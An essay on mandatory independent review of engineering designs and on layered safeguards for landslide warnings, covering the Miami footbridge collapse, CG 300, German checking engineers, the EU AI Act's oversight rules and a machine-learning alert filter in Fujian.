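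Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test of this kind. One pass mark they suggest is finding 70 percent of all cracks, more than the average inspector found in their trial. They also suggest stricter marks for longer or more dangerous cracks, and a score that counts false reports. They do not set a firm requirement, because their data are limited and highly variable.

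Checklists have weaker support. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation model design and check certificate* has the checker confirm that the data are accurate and complete, that the methods suit the problem, and that the results are consistent with the inputs and with expectations. Such a list can stop a checker from skipping a step, but the expectations have to come from a calculation or from knowledge of similar structures, and a checker can sign every line without having either. Sleipner's designers had expensive and very formal quality-assurance procedures that did not detect the errors. The operator's investigators found that few people had independently evaluated the results of the main analysis.

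The Purdue researchers also recommend giving inspectors a standard set of tools, detailed written procedures, regular feedback and enough time, and rotating them. They did not test whether feedback, rotation or extra time improves hands-on inspection. Rotation could plausibly help in a case like the Memphis bridge, because a new inspector does not share the previous one's habits or blind spots.

Arkansas now sends a licensed professional engineer to inspections of major bridges, has added an inspection team and uses more drones. It also plans to repeat ultrasonic tests about every ten years, as the investigators advised. Ultrasound can reveal cracks below the surface that visual inspection cannot, but only where the operator scans a wide enough strip of the weld.

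## Mandatory review in law and professional rules

Arkansas tightened its bridge inspections only after a crack nearly brought down a span. Many rules that mandate independent checks also followed disasters. Most of them require the checker to be more independent of the designer when a collapse could harm more people.

### Check categories for British highway structures

In the early 1970s, structures in Wales, Australia, Germany and Austria failed during construction. The British government then began to require a certificate that an independent checker had reviewed each design and its calculations. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), known as CG 300, sets out a recent version of the procedure for motorways and trunk roads. According to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*, most highway authorities use it, though each may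 have its own guidance on how and when to apply it. National Highways has since replaced the February 2025 version, so some details may have changed.

| Category | Typical structures | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single span under 5 metres, or a retaining wall between 1.5 and 2.5 metres high | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | A simple single span of 5 to 20 metres, or a retaining wall of 2.5 to 7 metres | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
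| 2 | Anything that fits no other category | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | A span over 50 metres, post-tensioned concrete, a novel design, or a retaining wall of 14 metres or more | A team from a separate organisation |

The designer proposes the category, and the approval authority can raise or lower it. For category 3, the authority must also accept the checker's experience and competence.

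The checker examines every aspect of the design and confirms that the drawings match the calculations. Checkers must build their own analytical models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, although the two can compare results as they go. This enforces the safer order described in the previous section, in which checkers calculate before they see the designer's answer. The authority approves only the principles of the design and does not review calculations, so an arithmetical error that the checker misses will probably reach the site. The authority must accept the certificates before construction can start, and a further certificate for the finished work before the public can use the structure.

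Under CG 300, the designer and the checker are both responsible for the accuracy of every computer program they use and for its validity in each application. That wording is broad enough to include a machine-learning model that predicts strength. Engineers using such a model would have to justify it for the particular slab or beam, and a good average score on test specimens would not be enough. Techniques outside the approved standards need a formal departure, which typically moves a simple structure up to category 2.

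The rule on separate models has a gap for learned models, because two firms could train separate models on the same public database, and both models could then fail on the cases it covers poorly.

### Germany and the Eurocodes

The building law of every German state requires independent checks of structural calculations. The national model code, which the states adapt, requires a check for nearly every building with an occupied floor more than 7 metres above the ground. It also requires one for smaller buildings, and for structures such as bridges and grandstands, if they meet set criteria for difficulty. The checker is a *Prüfingenieur*, an experienced structural engineer whom the state has examined and recognised. These engineers check the calculations and construction drawings and inspect the work on site. They may not check a project if they or their staff have had any other role in it.

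In many states the building authority commissions the checking engineer, while in others the owner may. An official scale sets the fee according to the size and difficulty of the structure, so a checker can't win the job by offering a less thorough check at a lower price.

The Eurocodes link checking to the consequence classes that also set the reliability index. An annex to EN 1990:2002 defines three design supervision levels for checking calculations, drawings and specifications. For structures such as farm buildings, the designers may check their own work. For ordinary homes and offices, someone else in the same organisation should check it. For grandstands and concert halls, the annex recommends a check by a different organisation. The annex is only advisory, and each country decides how to use it. The reliability index does not account for gross human error, so a country that adopts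 the index without the checks lacks the annex's safeguard against such errors.

### Slopes in Hong Kong and dams for mine waste

On 18 June 1972, two landslides in Hong Kong killed 138 people. After another fatal slide in 1976, the government set up a central office, now the Geotechnical Engineering Office, to control slope design. Its engineers check the ground investigation, the stability calculations and the proposed works. Private developers must submit slope designs for approval under the buildings law, and government departments send theirs to the office under administrative rules.

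The required safety margin also depends on the consequences of failure. Engineers express it as a factor of safety, the strength available to hold a slope divided by the strength needed. Under Hong Kong's slope manual, new slopes need a factor of 1.4 where failure would pose a high risk to life, and 1.2 where that risk is low. Government staff are more independent than private checkers because they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But when one office checks every design, an error in its guidance can affect all of them.

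Mining companies use a different arrangement for tailings dams, which hold back the wet waste from processing ore. In January 2019, one near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed about 270 people. A certification firm hired by the mine's owner had declared the dam stable four months earlier. In response, an industry association, the UN Environment Programme and a group of investors issued the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in 2020.

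Under that standard, a mine operator must appoint an independent review board for any dam whose failure would probably kill more than about ten people. The board's members must have had no direct part in the dam's design or operation. They review siting, design, construction, maintenance, monitoring and risk management throughout the dam's life. Less dangerous dams need only one senior reviewer. A separate dam safety review takes place every five years for the most dangerous dams and every ten for the others, and the same contractor may not carry out two in a row. This rotation addresses the problem at the Memphis bridge, where one inspector took part year after year. The operator still chooses and pays the reviewers, as at Brumadinho.

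| Regime | Legal force | Who does the strictest check | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 300, United Kingdom | Binding through contracts and approvals | A separate firm that the authority accepts | The whole design, with the checker's own models |
| Checking engineers, Germany | State law | A state-recognised engineer with no other role in the project | Calculations, drawings and site work |
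| EN 1990:2002 | Advice, unless a country makes it compulsory | A different organisation | Calculations, drawings and specifications |
| Slope control, Hong Kong | Law for private slopes, government rules for public ones | Government engineers | Ground investigation, stability and proposed works |
| Tailings standard | Voluntary, though many large mining companies have committed to it | A board of outside experts | The dam and its management, from siting to closure |

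Only the tailings standard requires outside experts to keep reviewing the monitoring of a structure in service. The other rules mainly cover design and construction, so an owner could install a machine-learning damage detector on an old bridge without being subject to any of them.

### The joint that failed in Miami

On 15 March 2018, a footbridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed onto the road below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), describes how a mandatory independent review missed the design error that caused the collapse. The bridge's designers used conventional software, not machine learning.

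The 53-metre main span relied on a single row of concrete members, mostly diagonals, which joined the deck to a canopy above. If one member failed, the whole span would fall. The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, mistakenly regarded the bridge as redundant because the concrete contained several steel rods and cables.

The collapse began at the north end, where a diagonal met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees. The diagonal pressed down on the deck and also pushed outwards, towards the end of the bridge, with about 1.6 times as much force. Friction and steel bars had to stop it sliding off. With the friction factor of 1 that the designers used,

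resistance = downward force + area of steel × strength of steel.

The Federal Highway Administration later estimated the outward push, including the safety factors on the loads, at about 8,160 kilonewtons (kN). The matching downward force was 8,160/1.6, or 5,100 kN, which left 3,060 kN for the steel to resist. The eight bars crossing the joint had a total area of about 3,100 square millimetres and a strength of 414 megapascals, so they could resist only about 1,280 kN. With the design code's further allowances, the joint needed roughly 3.7 times as much steel as it had.

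NTSB traced this shortage to two errors.

- **The load was too low.** FIGG had four computer models of the bridge. One gave an outward push of about 8,900 kN at this joint, but the designers used results from two others, which gave less than 4,450. The investigators could not find out why.
- **The strength was too high.** Designers normally multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 as a precaution. At this joint, weight helps by pressing the surfaces together, so the same factor made the joint look about 25 percent stronger. The Federal Highway Administration strongly recommends a factor of 0.9 there.

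After the collapse, four of the agency's engineers each modelled the span with a different program, and their values for the force pushing on the failed joint agreed to within about 2 percent. The engineers already knew which joint had failed, but their close agreement suggests that a competent second calculation of that joint would have exposed the error.

### How the independent review missed it

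Florida's transport department required an independent review because the design was unusual. The reviewer had to be an outside firm with no other role in the project, and had to verify the design with different programs and processes instead of just reading the designers' calculations. As written, this rule was about as strict as CG 300's for category 3, which would have included this span because of its length alone.

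FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review. In June 2016 the department told the firm this was not allowed, so FIGG had to find an outside reviewer, which nobody had budgeted for. Louis Berger, an engineering company, offered to do the work for $110,000. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then accepted $61,000 for the same scope and cut the schedule from ten weeks to seven.

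The company's engineer built a separate model of the bridge, as the rule required, but it covered only the finished structure and the forces in its members. He did not check the joints or the construction stages. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and the designers had not agreed on the money and time for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract.

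The reviewer's model of the finished bridge may well have contained the information he needed. FIGG's model of the finished bridge gave the largest push at the joint that failed. If the reviewer's model gave a similar value, comparing it with the joint's strength would have revealed the problem without any analysis of the construction stages. The review's independence helped little because the reviewer's calculation stopped before that comparison.

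The state's manual asked for a comprehensive review but did not mention joints. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might have been prevented if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to check every joint. That conclusion benefits from hindsight, since a list of required checks written before 2018 might have named other details, but joints are an obvious place to check in any truss.

Louis Berger was not qualified for this work either. Florida required three licensed engineers, each with at least five years' experience in designing complex concrete bridges. The department had rejected the company's application in 2013 because it lacked that experience. Because of a data error, the department's website still listed the company as qualified, and the company told FIGG that it was. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and the department did not check its own files.

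It also let FIGG submit the nearly finished plans without the reviewer's comments and interim certificate. In February 2017, Louis Berger signed and sealed a final certificate that the plans for the span complied with the requirements. Anyone relying on the paperwork would have thought an expert had verified the whole design.

### Nineteen days of cracks

People had several more chances to find the error. On 24 February 2018, workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud crack, and inspectors found damage at the joint. On 10 March, contractors moved the span into position over the road and released the tension in two steel rods inside the diagonal. The cracks at the joint then widened to more than 40 times the limit of about 0.4 millimetres that is often accepted for reinforced concrete.

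The construction company asked FIGG about the cracks, and on 13 March FIGG replied twice that they were not a safety issue. FIGG's lead engineer inspected the cracks himself on the morning of 15 March. At a meeting an hour later, he said they looked more significant in person than in the photographs, but again assured the university, the state and the contractors that there was no safety concern.

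FIGG decided to tighten the rods again, expecting this to return the bridge to its earlier condition. But tightening added more outward push than downward force, and the cracked concrete could not regain its former strength. The firm that supervised construction asked for a peer review of the repairs before work began. FIGG's lead engineer did not consider the tightening a design change, so nobody reviewed it. The span fell just after workers finished tightening the rods, while traffic was stopped at a red light underneath.

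The NTSB found that this work did change the design and needed an independent review. It also found that everyone involved knew about the cracks but nobody closed the road, although the authorities had closed it completely for the move five days earlier. CG 300 would have treated such work as a change that needs fresh approval, but such a rule only works if the engineer admits that the work is a change.

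The investigators recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at all joints in such bridges and to submit proof of their qualifications before certifying anything. They also recommended closing both the bridge and the road beneath it as soon as structural cracks appear during construction. In July 2019 the state passed a law requiring its transport department to review designs for any transport project on, over or under the department's land.

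### Responsibility for an answer from AI

In the United States, state licensing laws generally let engineers seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their responsible charge, meaning their direct control and personal supervision. Sealing a design makes the engineer responsible for it, including any prediction from a learned model that it relies on, even if nobody can explain how the model reached that prediction. Licensing boards can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks these laws.

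The US National Society of Professional Engineers applied the same principle to AI in an ethics opinion, Case 24-02, about a hypothetical engineer who used AI tools to write a groundwater report and draft design plans. He reviewed the report carefully but only skimmed the plans, in which the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The ethics board concluded that using AI was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans. He had also entered the client's confidential information into a public tool without permission. The board found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they use AI unless the contract requires it.

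Such opinions are advisory, so a licensing board may find one persuasive but does not have to follow it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' 2024 policy statement on AI, also advisory, states that AI cannot replace an engineer's professional judgement and that the engineer remains responsible.

Neither document sets a test that a learned model must pass, so an engineer who follows them still can't be sure that a prediction is safe. The view on disclosure also gives weak protection, because a checker who doesn't know that a beam's strength came from a learned model has no reason to ask whether the beam lies outside the model's training data. CG 300 gives better protection here, because the designer must agree the method of analysis with the checker and the authority before detailed design begins.

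### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only part of this field. As adopted in 2024, it sets strict duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in products, such as lifts and machinery, that need outside certification under listed EU laws. The list does not include the law on construction products. High-risk systems also include those for listed uses, such as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

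| Use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A strength model in a design office | Not high-risk | Structural design is not a listed use |
| A bridge monitor that stops road traffic when it detects damage | High-risk | It protects people in the operation of road traffic |
| A monitor that protects a dam used for drinking water or electricity | High-risk | It is a safety component in a listed supply |
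| The same kind of monitor on a railway bridge | Not high-risk as a listed use | The infrastructure entry names road traffic but not railways |
| A public warning of landslides, floods or earthquakes | Not high-risk in itself | The list does not name hazard warnings |
| A model that decides where to send rescue crews first | High-risk | Dispatching emergency services is a listed use |

These classifications are based on the Act's wording, which regulators have yet to apply to such systems. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work and pose no significant risk, so a damage score that only helps an inspector decide which bridge to visit first may be exempt. An exemption would be hard to justify if the same score controlled the traffic lights.

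Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system safely.

Under the EU AI Act, the operator of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require anyone to repeat the calculation or check every output. It requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, so the requirement does not apply when a system decides whether a cracked bridge stays open. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust against errors and mentions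 redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve this.

The power to override a model is a weak safeguard against silent failures. An operator can inspect the bridge and reject a false alarm, but a missed event produces no output to reject. In Miami, several organisations could see cracks and had a role in closing the road, but they deferred to one engineer's assurance.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the duties apply, an operator in the EU who installs a learned bridge monitor has no duty under Article 14. Under the original Act, most systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later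 changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. The exemption matters for bridges because their monitoring systems may stay in place for many years.

### Whether compulsory checks are worth their cost

The evidence that required checks reduce failures is encouraging but indirect. National Highways states that its procedures should reduce the possibility of errors, but does not give failure rates with and without them. A controlled trial would be hard to justify because some people would have to use unchecked bridges.

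Hong Kong has the best long-term evidence on mandatory checks. Its government estimates that by 2010 the landslide risk from man-made slopes had fallen to less than a quarter of the 1977 level. Checks on new slopes must have helped, since the population and the number of buildings grew. But the government also strengthened thousands of old slopes and introduced public warnings, so the figure does not show how much the checks contributed.

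In 1976, the Swiss researchers Matousek and Schneider analysed about 800 cases of structural damage. They judged that careful attention by the next person in the process could have caught about a third of the errors, and that additional checks could have caught more than half. These shares are probably too high, because an error is easier to see once the building has failed. They also leave out the errors that checkers did catch.

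Every check takes time and money, however. In Miami, the cheaper review saved $49,000 and three weeks compared with the original offer. Those savings are trivial next to six deaths, but most reviews find nothing that would have killed anyone, and they have to be paid for too. Grading checks by consequence is sensible because it puts the most effort where an error would do the most harm, but it works less well for rare inputs. A small retaining wall with an unusual combination of soil and loading could get only a brief check, even though a learned model is more likely to be wrong about it than about a large ordinary bridge. A rule for learned models should therefore also raise the level of checking when a design lies outside the training data. CG 300 has a similar rule, which puts novel designs in category 3 whatever their size.

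Review can also become a formality. The certificates in Miami were wrong even though they were signed and sealed, and the dam at Brumadinho collapsed despite having a certificate. It is easier to verify that a reviewer signed a certificate than that the reviewer did the work well. Requiring specific calculations makes the work easier to verify, but a reviewer may then check only what is on the list. For machine-learning models, the list could include checking the range of the training data, calculating the critical members separately and identifying any input that the model leaves out.

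A harder problem is that people may take less care when they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes, even though CG 300 states that official approval does not relieve designers or checkers of any responsibility. In the previous section's example, a checker who caught 65 percent of the dangerous errors reduced them from 1 to 0.35 per 1,000 designs. If a design firm relies on that checker and makes three times as many dangerous errors, 1.05 per 1,000 remain after the check, slightly more than if there had been no check. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, described the reverse in Miami, where the other organisations seemed to leave everything to the lead engineer.

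Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Florida's requirement of three experienced engineers excluded a company large enough to bid for the work, and stricter rules would exclude more. Reviewing a machine-learning model that predicts concrete strength requires knowledge of both concrete and machine learning, and specialists in the two fields have had little contact. If the law immediately required such reviewers for every project, prices and delays would rise, and some clients would look for a less rigorous reviewer.

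The strongest case is therefore for compulsory review of a few high-consequence or unfamiliar designs by a reviewer the designer does not choose or pay. Germany comes closest to this when the building authority commissions the checking engineer, and its official fee scale removes the price pressure that cut the Miami review almost in half. Even then, the check protects people only if the engineer repeats the critical calculation.

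## A slope warning system with all the safeguards combined

Reviewers usually check a design once, before construction, but an unstable slope above a village needs checking every day, sometimes for decades. The operators of its warning system combine several kinds of sensor, automatic thresholds, people who assess the data, and an evacuation plan. *The use of monitoring, modelling, and forecasting in Landslide Early Warning Systems*, a session programme from the European Geosciences Union's 2026 assembly, divides such a system into monitoring, modelling, forecasting, warning and response. On a single slope, operators mostly measure movement and water directly and set thresholds for evacuating people or closing a road. Several of the learned models in the programme are still prototypes.

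### Overlapping instruments at Åknes

Åknes is a moving rock slope above a fjord in western Norway. Up to 55 million cubic metres of rock could fall into the water and send a tsunami into the towns along the shore. *Åknes* (Kristensen, Blikra and Hole, 2010), a report from the slope's warning centre, describes how the warning system worked at the time.

| Instrument | What it measures | Movement in a day that sends a text message | Known problem |
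|---|---|---|---|
| Extensometers | Distance across a crack | 1.5–3 mm | They measure in one direction only |
| Lasers | Distance to a reflector | 3–7 mm | Noise sets off many messages |
| GPS antennas | Position in three dimensions | 15–20 mm | Their power cables can break |
| Robotic surveying station | Positions of about 25 prisms | 20 mm | It did not work properly for its first two years |
| Borehole columns | Movement at depth | 1.3 mm | Lightning disabled one, and a casing that probably bent made another show rock moving uphill |

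The fastest antenna normally moved 62 millimetres a year, or 0.17 millimetres a day, so the GPS threshold was about a hundred times that speed. The extensometers could respond to much smaller changes. The centre also had eight geophones, which record vibration, but doubted that they could be used to trigger messages, because avalanches and passing animals also set them off.

In September 2007, six GPS antennas all appeared to drop by 5 to 8 centimetres within two days. The cause was a new setting in the software that corrects for the atmosphere. A majority vote among the antennas would have confirmed the drop, because they shared that software. The extensometers did not use the software, so they could have exposed the error.

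The text messages went to the person on duty and never changed the alert level by themselves. That person checked every sensor each day, and a duty geologist also checked the data. These daily checks gave some protection against silent failures, because staff looked at the data even when no threshold had been crossed. The routine used thresholds and human judgement but no learned model. The Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE) now monitors the slope, and NORSAR's *Åknes Rock Slide* describes eight more geophones installed in a borehole in 2017.

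Overlapping instruments protect only the ground they cover. *Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway* (Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap in coverage at Mannen, another Norwegian slope. NVE's network there dates from 2009 and includes eight satellite-positioning antennas, two lasers and seven extensometers. At first, none of these stood on a small section called Veslemannen, which was also outside the original radar's view. NVE did not discover that this section was moving fast until 2014, after installing a new radar.

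### The evacuation of Blatten

On 19 May 2025, the authorities evacuated Blatten, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. Nine days later, part of the Kleines Nesthorn peak collapsed onto the Birch Glacier. The glacier gave way, and about 9 million cubic metres of ice and rock buried the village. Geoprevent, which supplied the radar, reports in *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental* (2026) that one person died and the avalanche buried 130 houses.

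*Alpine communities face uncertain future after 2025 glacier collapse* (2025) reports that a trained observer for the avalanche warning service noticed the first sign, a small rockfall above the village, on 14 May. Science Feedback reports that specialists had watched the glacier for decades as a potential hazard, and that the peak was visibly unstable in the two weeks before the collapse.

Geoprevent installed its radar on the day of the evacuation, so the radar is very unlikely to have prompted the decision. But it showed unusually fast movement in the lower part of the peak and at the front of the glacier, which gave the authorities good reason to keep people away. They published the data to explain the evacuation. On 27 May the company added a camera, which recorded the glacier moving more than 10 metres a day in the last hours before it collapsed.

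The radar had to send about a gigabyte of data to the company's servers over the valley's mobile network, but journalists covering the emergency were using up the network's capacity. A test on a quiet day would not have revealed this problem. The local provider gave the radar priority, and a satellite link served as a backup.

Carrel, Gassner and colleagues write in *Monitoring of the "Kleines Nesthorn" and of the Birch Glacier* (2026) that "complex algorithms" helped turn the camera images into measurements of movement. They do not say whether any of these algorithms used machine learning, so the Blatten case is not evidence for or against machine-learning models. Consulting experts assessed the measurements, and the authorities decided what to do.

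*What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier*, from the Swiss research institute WSL, credits systematic surveillance and the precautionary evacuation with largely preventing a tragedy like the 2002 Kolka glacier collapse in Russia, which killed 125 people. That judgement is fair, but the mountain also showed signs of instability two weeks before the collapse. If no collapse had followed, many people would have called the evacuation a false alarm.

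### Two million alerts in Fujian

A province with hundreds of small unstable slopes cannot give each one the attention that Blatten received. In Fujian, in south-east China, crackmeters measure how far cracks in the ground have opened, and fixed thresholds trigger alerts in four colours. In one example setting, a crack that widens by 20 millimetres in a day triggers a blue alert, and 150 millimetres in a day triggers a red alert. Experts then review the movement and the rainfall before they confirm a warning.

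Ouyang, Li and colleagues report in a 2026 preprint, *Reducing False Alarms in Small-Scale Slope Early Warning Systems*, that the province's platform received about two million alerts from all its devices in five years. Experts validated just over 500, or about one in 4,000. Sensor faults caused many of the others, for example by making the readings jump or oscillate.

The researchers trained a neural network to sort real crackmeter alerts from false ones. One branch receives 15 days of hourly movement and rainfall, and the other receives the last 100 raw readings before the alert. Each branch cuts its data into short overlapping segments and compares each segment only with earlier ones, because rain comes before the movement it causes. Five trained copies of the network each estimate the probability that the alert is real, and the filter accepts the alert if the average is at least 0.5.

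The test set contained 139 real alerts and 1,060 false ones. The filter accepted 130 of the real alerts and 13 of the false ones, so 91 percent of the alerts it accepted were real. That share would be far lower in service, where real alerts are much rarer. If the same error rates applied to all two million alerts, the filter would accept about 470 real ones and 24,500 false ones, so 98 percent of the accepted alerts would be false. Even so, the filter would cut the experts' workload by a factor of 80.

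Two anonymous referees raised objections in the journal's public discussion of *Reducing False Alarms in Small-Scale Slope Early Warning Systems* (2026). One said that the study never defines a false alarm, which could mean a broken sensor, a cautious warning, or a slope that moved but did not collapse. The same referee doubted that a crack's width represents the movement of a whole slope. The referee also argued that thresholds should suit each site and that a sophisticated model may be compensating for oversimplified monitoring.

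The other referee recommended only minor revisions but questioned the data. Field inspections had confirmed 93 real alerts, and the researchers expanded these to 255 by adding nearby readings from the same episodes. The model may therefore have learned to recognise those episodes rather than landslides in general. The researchers may also have computed some scaling values from the training and test data together. The real alerts came from only 52 sensors, so the test covers far fewer slopes than the number of alerts suggests.

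### How a filter can remove a rare true alarm

A filter can only remove alerts, so it cannot catch a movement that the threshold missed. It can also remove an alert about a real danger, and is most likely to do so when that danger looks unlike the real alerts in its training data.

This happened in the test, where the filter missed eight real alerts in at least three of five training runs. All eight came from two sensors. At one of them, the crack had partly closed before it opened. The researchers think the front of the slide had met an obstacle and been pushed upwards. None of the real alerts in the training data had this pattern, and the filter gave one of these alerts an average probability of 0.06 of being real. As the slope kept moving, the probability rose to 0.22 and then to 0.53, when the filter accepted an alert. At the other sensor, a burst of noise reduced the probability from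 0.97 to as little as 0.10, although the danger was real.

The overall miss rate of 6.5 percent does not show this clustering. People below most of the slopes were well protected, but at these two, one alert after another could have been rejected.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest lowering the acceptance level to 0.4, or accepting any alert that one of five models accepts. Neither change would have led the filter to accept the alert with a probability of 0.06, because if five runs average 0.06, none of them can be above 0.30. Their proposal to require someone to investigate when a sensor keeps sending alerts that the filter rejects is more useful here. However, shallow slides in Fujian can go from first movement to collapse in minutes to hours, which may not leave enough time to investigate.

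At the rates above, spot checks would rarely find a wrongly rejected alert, because only about 32 of the 1,975,000 rejected alerts would be real.

A rule based on rainfall alone missed only four of the 139 real alerts, fewer than the filter did, but accepted about 510 false ones. The province could send an expert every alert that either method accepts, but that would bring back nearly half of the false alarms.

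### An illustrative calculation with three safeguards

Suppose a learned model, a simple velocity threshold and a duty geologist all monitor the same slope, and any one of them can raise the alarm. Suppose also that one percent of dangerous movements are unfamiliar to the model. The rates below are invented, and the calculation assumes that each of the three misses movements independently of the others within each class, familiar and unfamiliar.

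| Safeguard | Familiar events missed | Unfamiliar events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 2% | 60% |
| Velocity threshold | 5% | 20% |
| Duty geologist | 10% | 30% |

Of 10,000 dangerous movements, 9,900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar.

- All three miss 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 of the familiar events, or 1 in 10,000, which comes to 0.99 events.
- All three miss 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.30 of the unfamiliar events, or 3.6 percent, which comes to 3.6 events.

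The system therefore misses about 4.6 events in 10,000, and 78 percent of those misses come from the unfamiliar 1 percent of events. Multiplying the average miss rates (2.58, 5.15 and 10.2 percent) gives only 1.4 in 10,000. That estimate is too low because the same events are hard for all three, as with the separately written programs.

| Change | Missed events in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
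| Model misses 1% of familiar events instead of 2% | 4.1 |
| Model misses no familiar events at all | 3.6 |
| Model misses 50% of unfamiliar events instead of 60% | 4.0 |
| Geologist misses 20% of unfamiliar events instead of 30% | 3.4 |
| Threshold misses 10% of unfamiliar events instead of 20% | 2.8 |

Making the model perfect on familiar events would remove only about a fifth of the misses. Of the ten-point improvements, the one to the threshold helps most, because it catches events that the two weaker safeguards would often miss. The benefit depends on the proportional change in a rate, so halving any one of the three miss rates for unfamiliar events would give the same 2.8. It may be easier to halve the model's 60 percent, for example by adding simulated landslides to the training data, than to halve the threshold's 20 percent.

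The model is still worth having, because without it the other two would miss about 56 events in 10,000. If the geologist looked at the slope only after the threshold had responded, this check would add nothing to detection, and the misses would rise to 22 in 10,000. Automation bias could have a similar effect.

How the operator connects the safeguards matters more than any change in the table above. The next table uses the original miss rates and assumes that a safeguard used to confirm alerts wrongly rejects real ones at the same rate. This probably overstates how often the geologist would reject a real alert.

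| Arrangement | Missed events in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Any of the three can raise the alarm | 4.6 |
| Threshold or geologist can raise it, with no model | 56 |
| Model filters the threshold's alerts, and the geologist watches the slope separately | 89 |
| Geologist must confirm each threshold alert, with no model | 1,480 |
| Model filters the threshold's alerts, and the geologist must confirm those that pass | 1,680 |

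The model reduces the misses from 56 to 4.6 when used as an extra source of alarms, but raises them to 89 when used as a filter. An operator who needs a filter should therefore keep at least one way to trigger an evacuation that bypasses it.

### False alarms and staged alert levels

Letting any one safeguard trigger an evacuation would cause many false evacuations. Suppose that on a quiet day the probability of a false alarm is 0.5 percent for the model, 2 percent for the threshold and 0.2 percent for the geologist. Together they would cause about ten false evacuations a year. If a dangerous movement occurred once in ten years, residents would leave home unnecessarily about 98 times for each real danger, and many would stop leaving. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce false evacuations to one in 18 years, but the system would miss 106 dangerous movements in 10,000 instead of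 4.6.

Staged alert levels allow different actions to have different triggers. Any one safeguard can trigger a minor response, such as extra staff or more frequent measurements, while an evacuation needs stronger evidence. At Åknes, green covered normal movement of 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres a day and seasonal peaks of five to ten times that. Yellow meant the speed kept rising beyond the seasonal pattern, orange meant the slope was accelerating, and red meant evacuation.

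But the intermediate check must be very reliable. If staff wrongly dismissed one real danger in 100 after an orange alert, they would add about 100 misses in 10,000, over twenty times as many as the three safeguards miss together. A safer rule is to raise the alert to red after a set time unless staff have found a harmless cause.

Using staged warning levels at Veslemannen, NVE declared red and evacuated the danger zone 16 times between 2014 and 2019. The main collapse came only after the last evacuation. NVE rejects the description of the other 15 as false alarms because a red level meant a high hazard, not a prediction of collapse. It raised its velocity thresholds at least once in most years, but the slope kept getting faster, from a maximum of about 5 centimetres a day in the first years to more than 60 in the last two. Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues attribute the residents' continued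 acceptance mainly to the time NVE spent explaining its decisions.

NVE could not rely on getting a precise forecast of the collapse. The usual forecasting method, inverse velocity, plots 1 divided by the slope's speed against time and extends the line to zero, which marks the predicted collapse. If a slope speeds up from 10 to 20 centimetres a day over four days, the inverse falls from 10 to 5 days per metre, so the line reaches zero four days later. Rain disrupts this pattern by temporarily speeding up the slope. At Veslemannen, a line through the last two weeks of data gave a collapse time 12 to 42 hours too late, and a line through the final day's data gave one about five hours too early. The researchers chose both periods after the collapse.

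The levels gave NVE time to act without a forecast. NVE raised the level from yellow to orange on 28 August 2019 and to red on 31 August. Trains kept running at first, but police, the driver and NVE held a conference call during each passage while staff watched the slope. NVE tightened its precautions on 4 September, when the railway closed. The slope collapsed the next evening without hitting any buildings.

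In the final hours, the slope moved too fast for the radar to measure reliably. In the last hour, the plotted speed fell to zero, and fog and darkness blocked the cameras. An automatic system that relied on the plot could have cancelled the alarm just before the collapse. Staff had recognised the problem that afternoon and estimated the speed from the pattern of fringes in the radar images instead, and the danger zone was already empty.

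Some slopes move too fast for a response in stages. One crack in Fujian widened sharply within three minutes during torrential rain. On such slopes, the operator has to either let a single automatic alarm trigger the evacuation and accept more false alarms, or move people out when heavy rain is forecast. NVE also sometimes used the weather forecast at Veslemannen, so that residents would not have to leave in the middle of the night.
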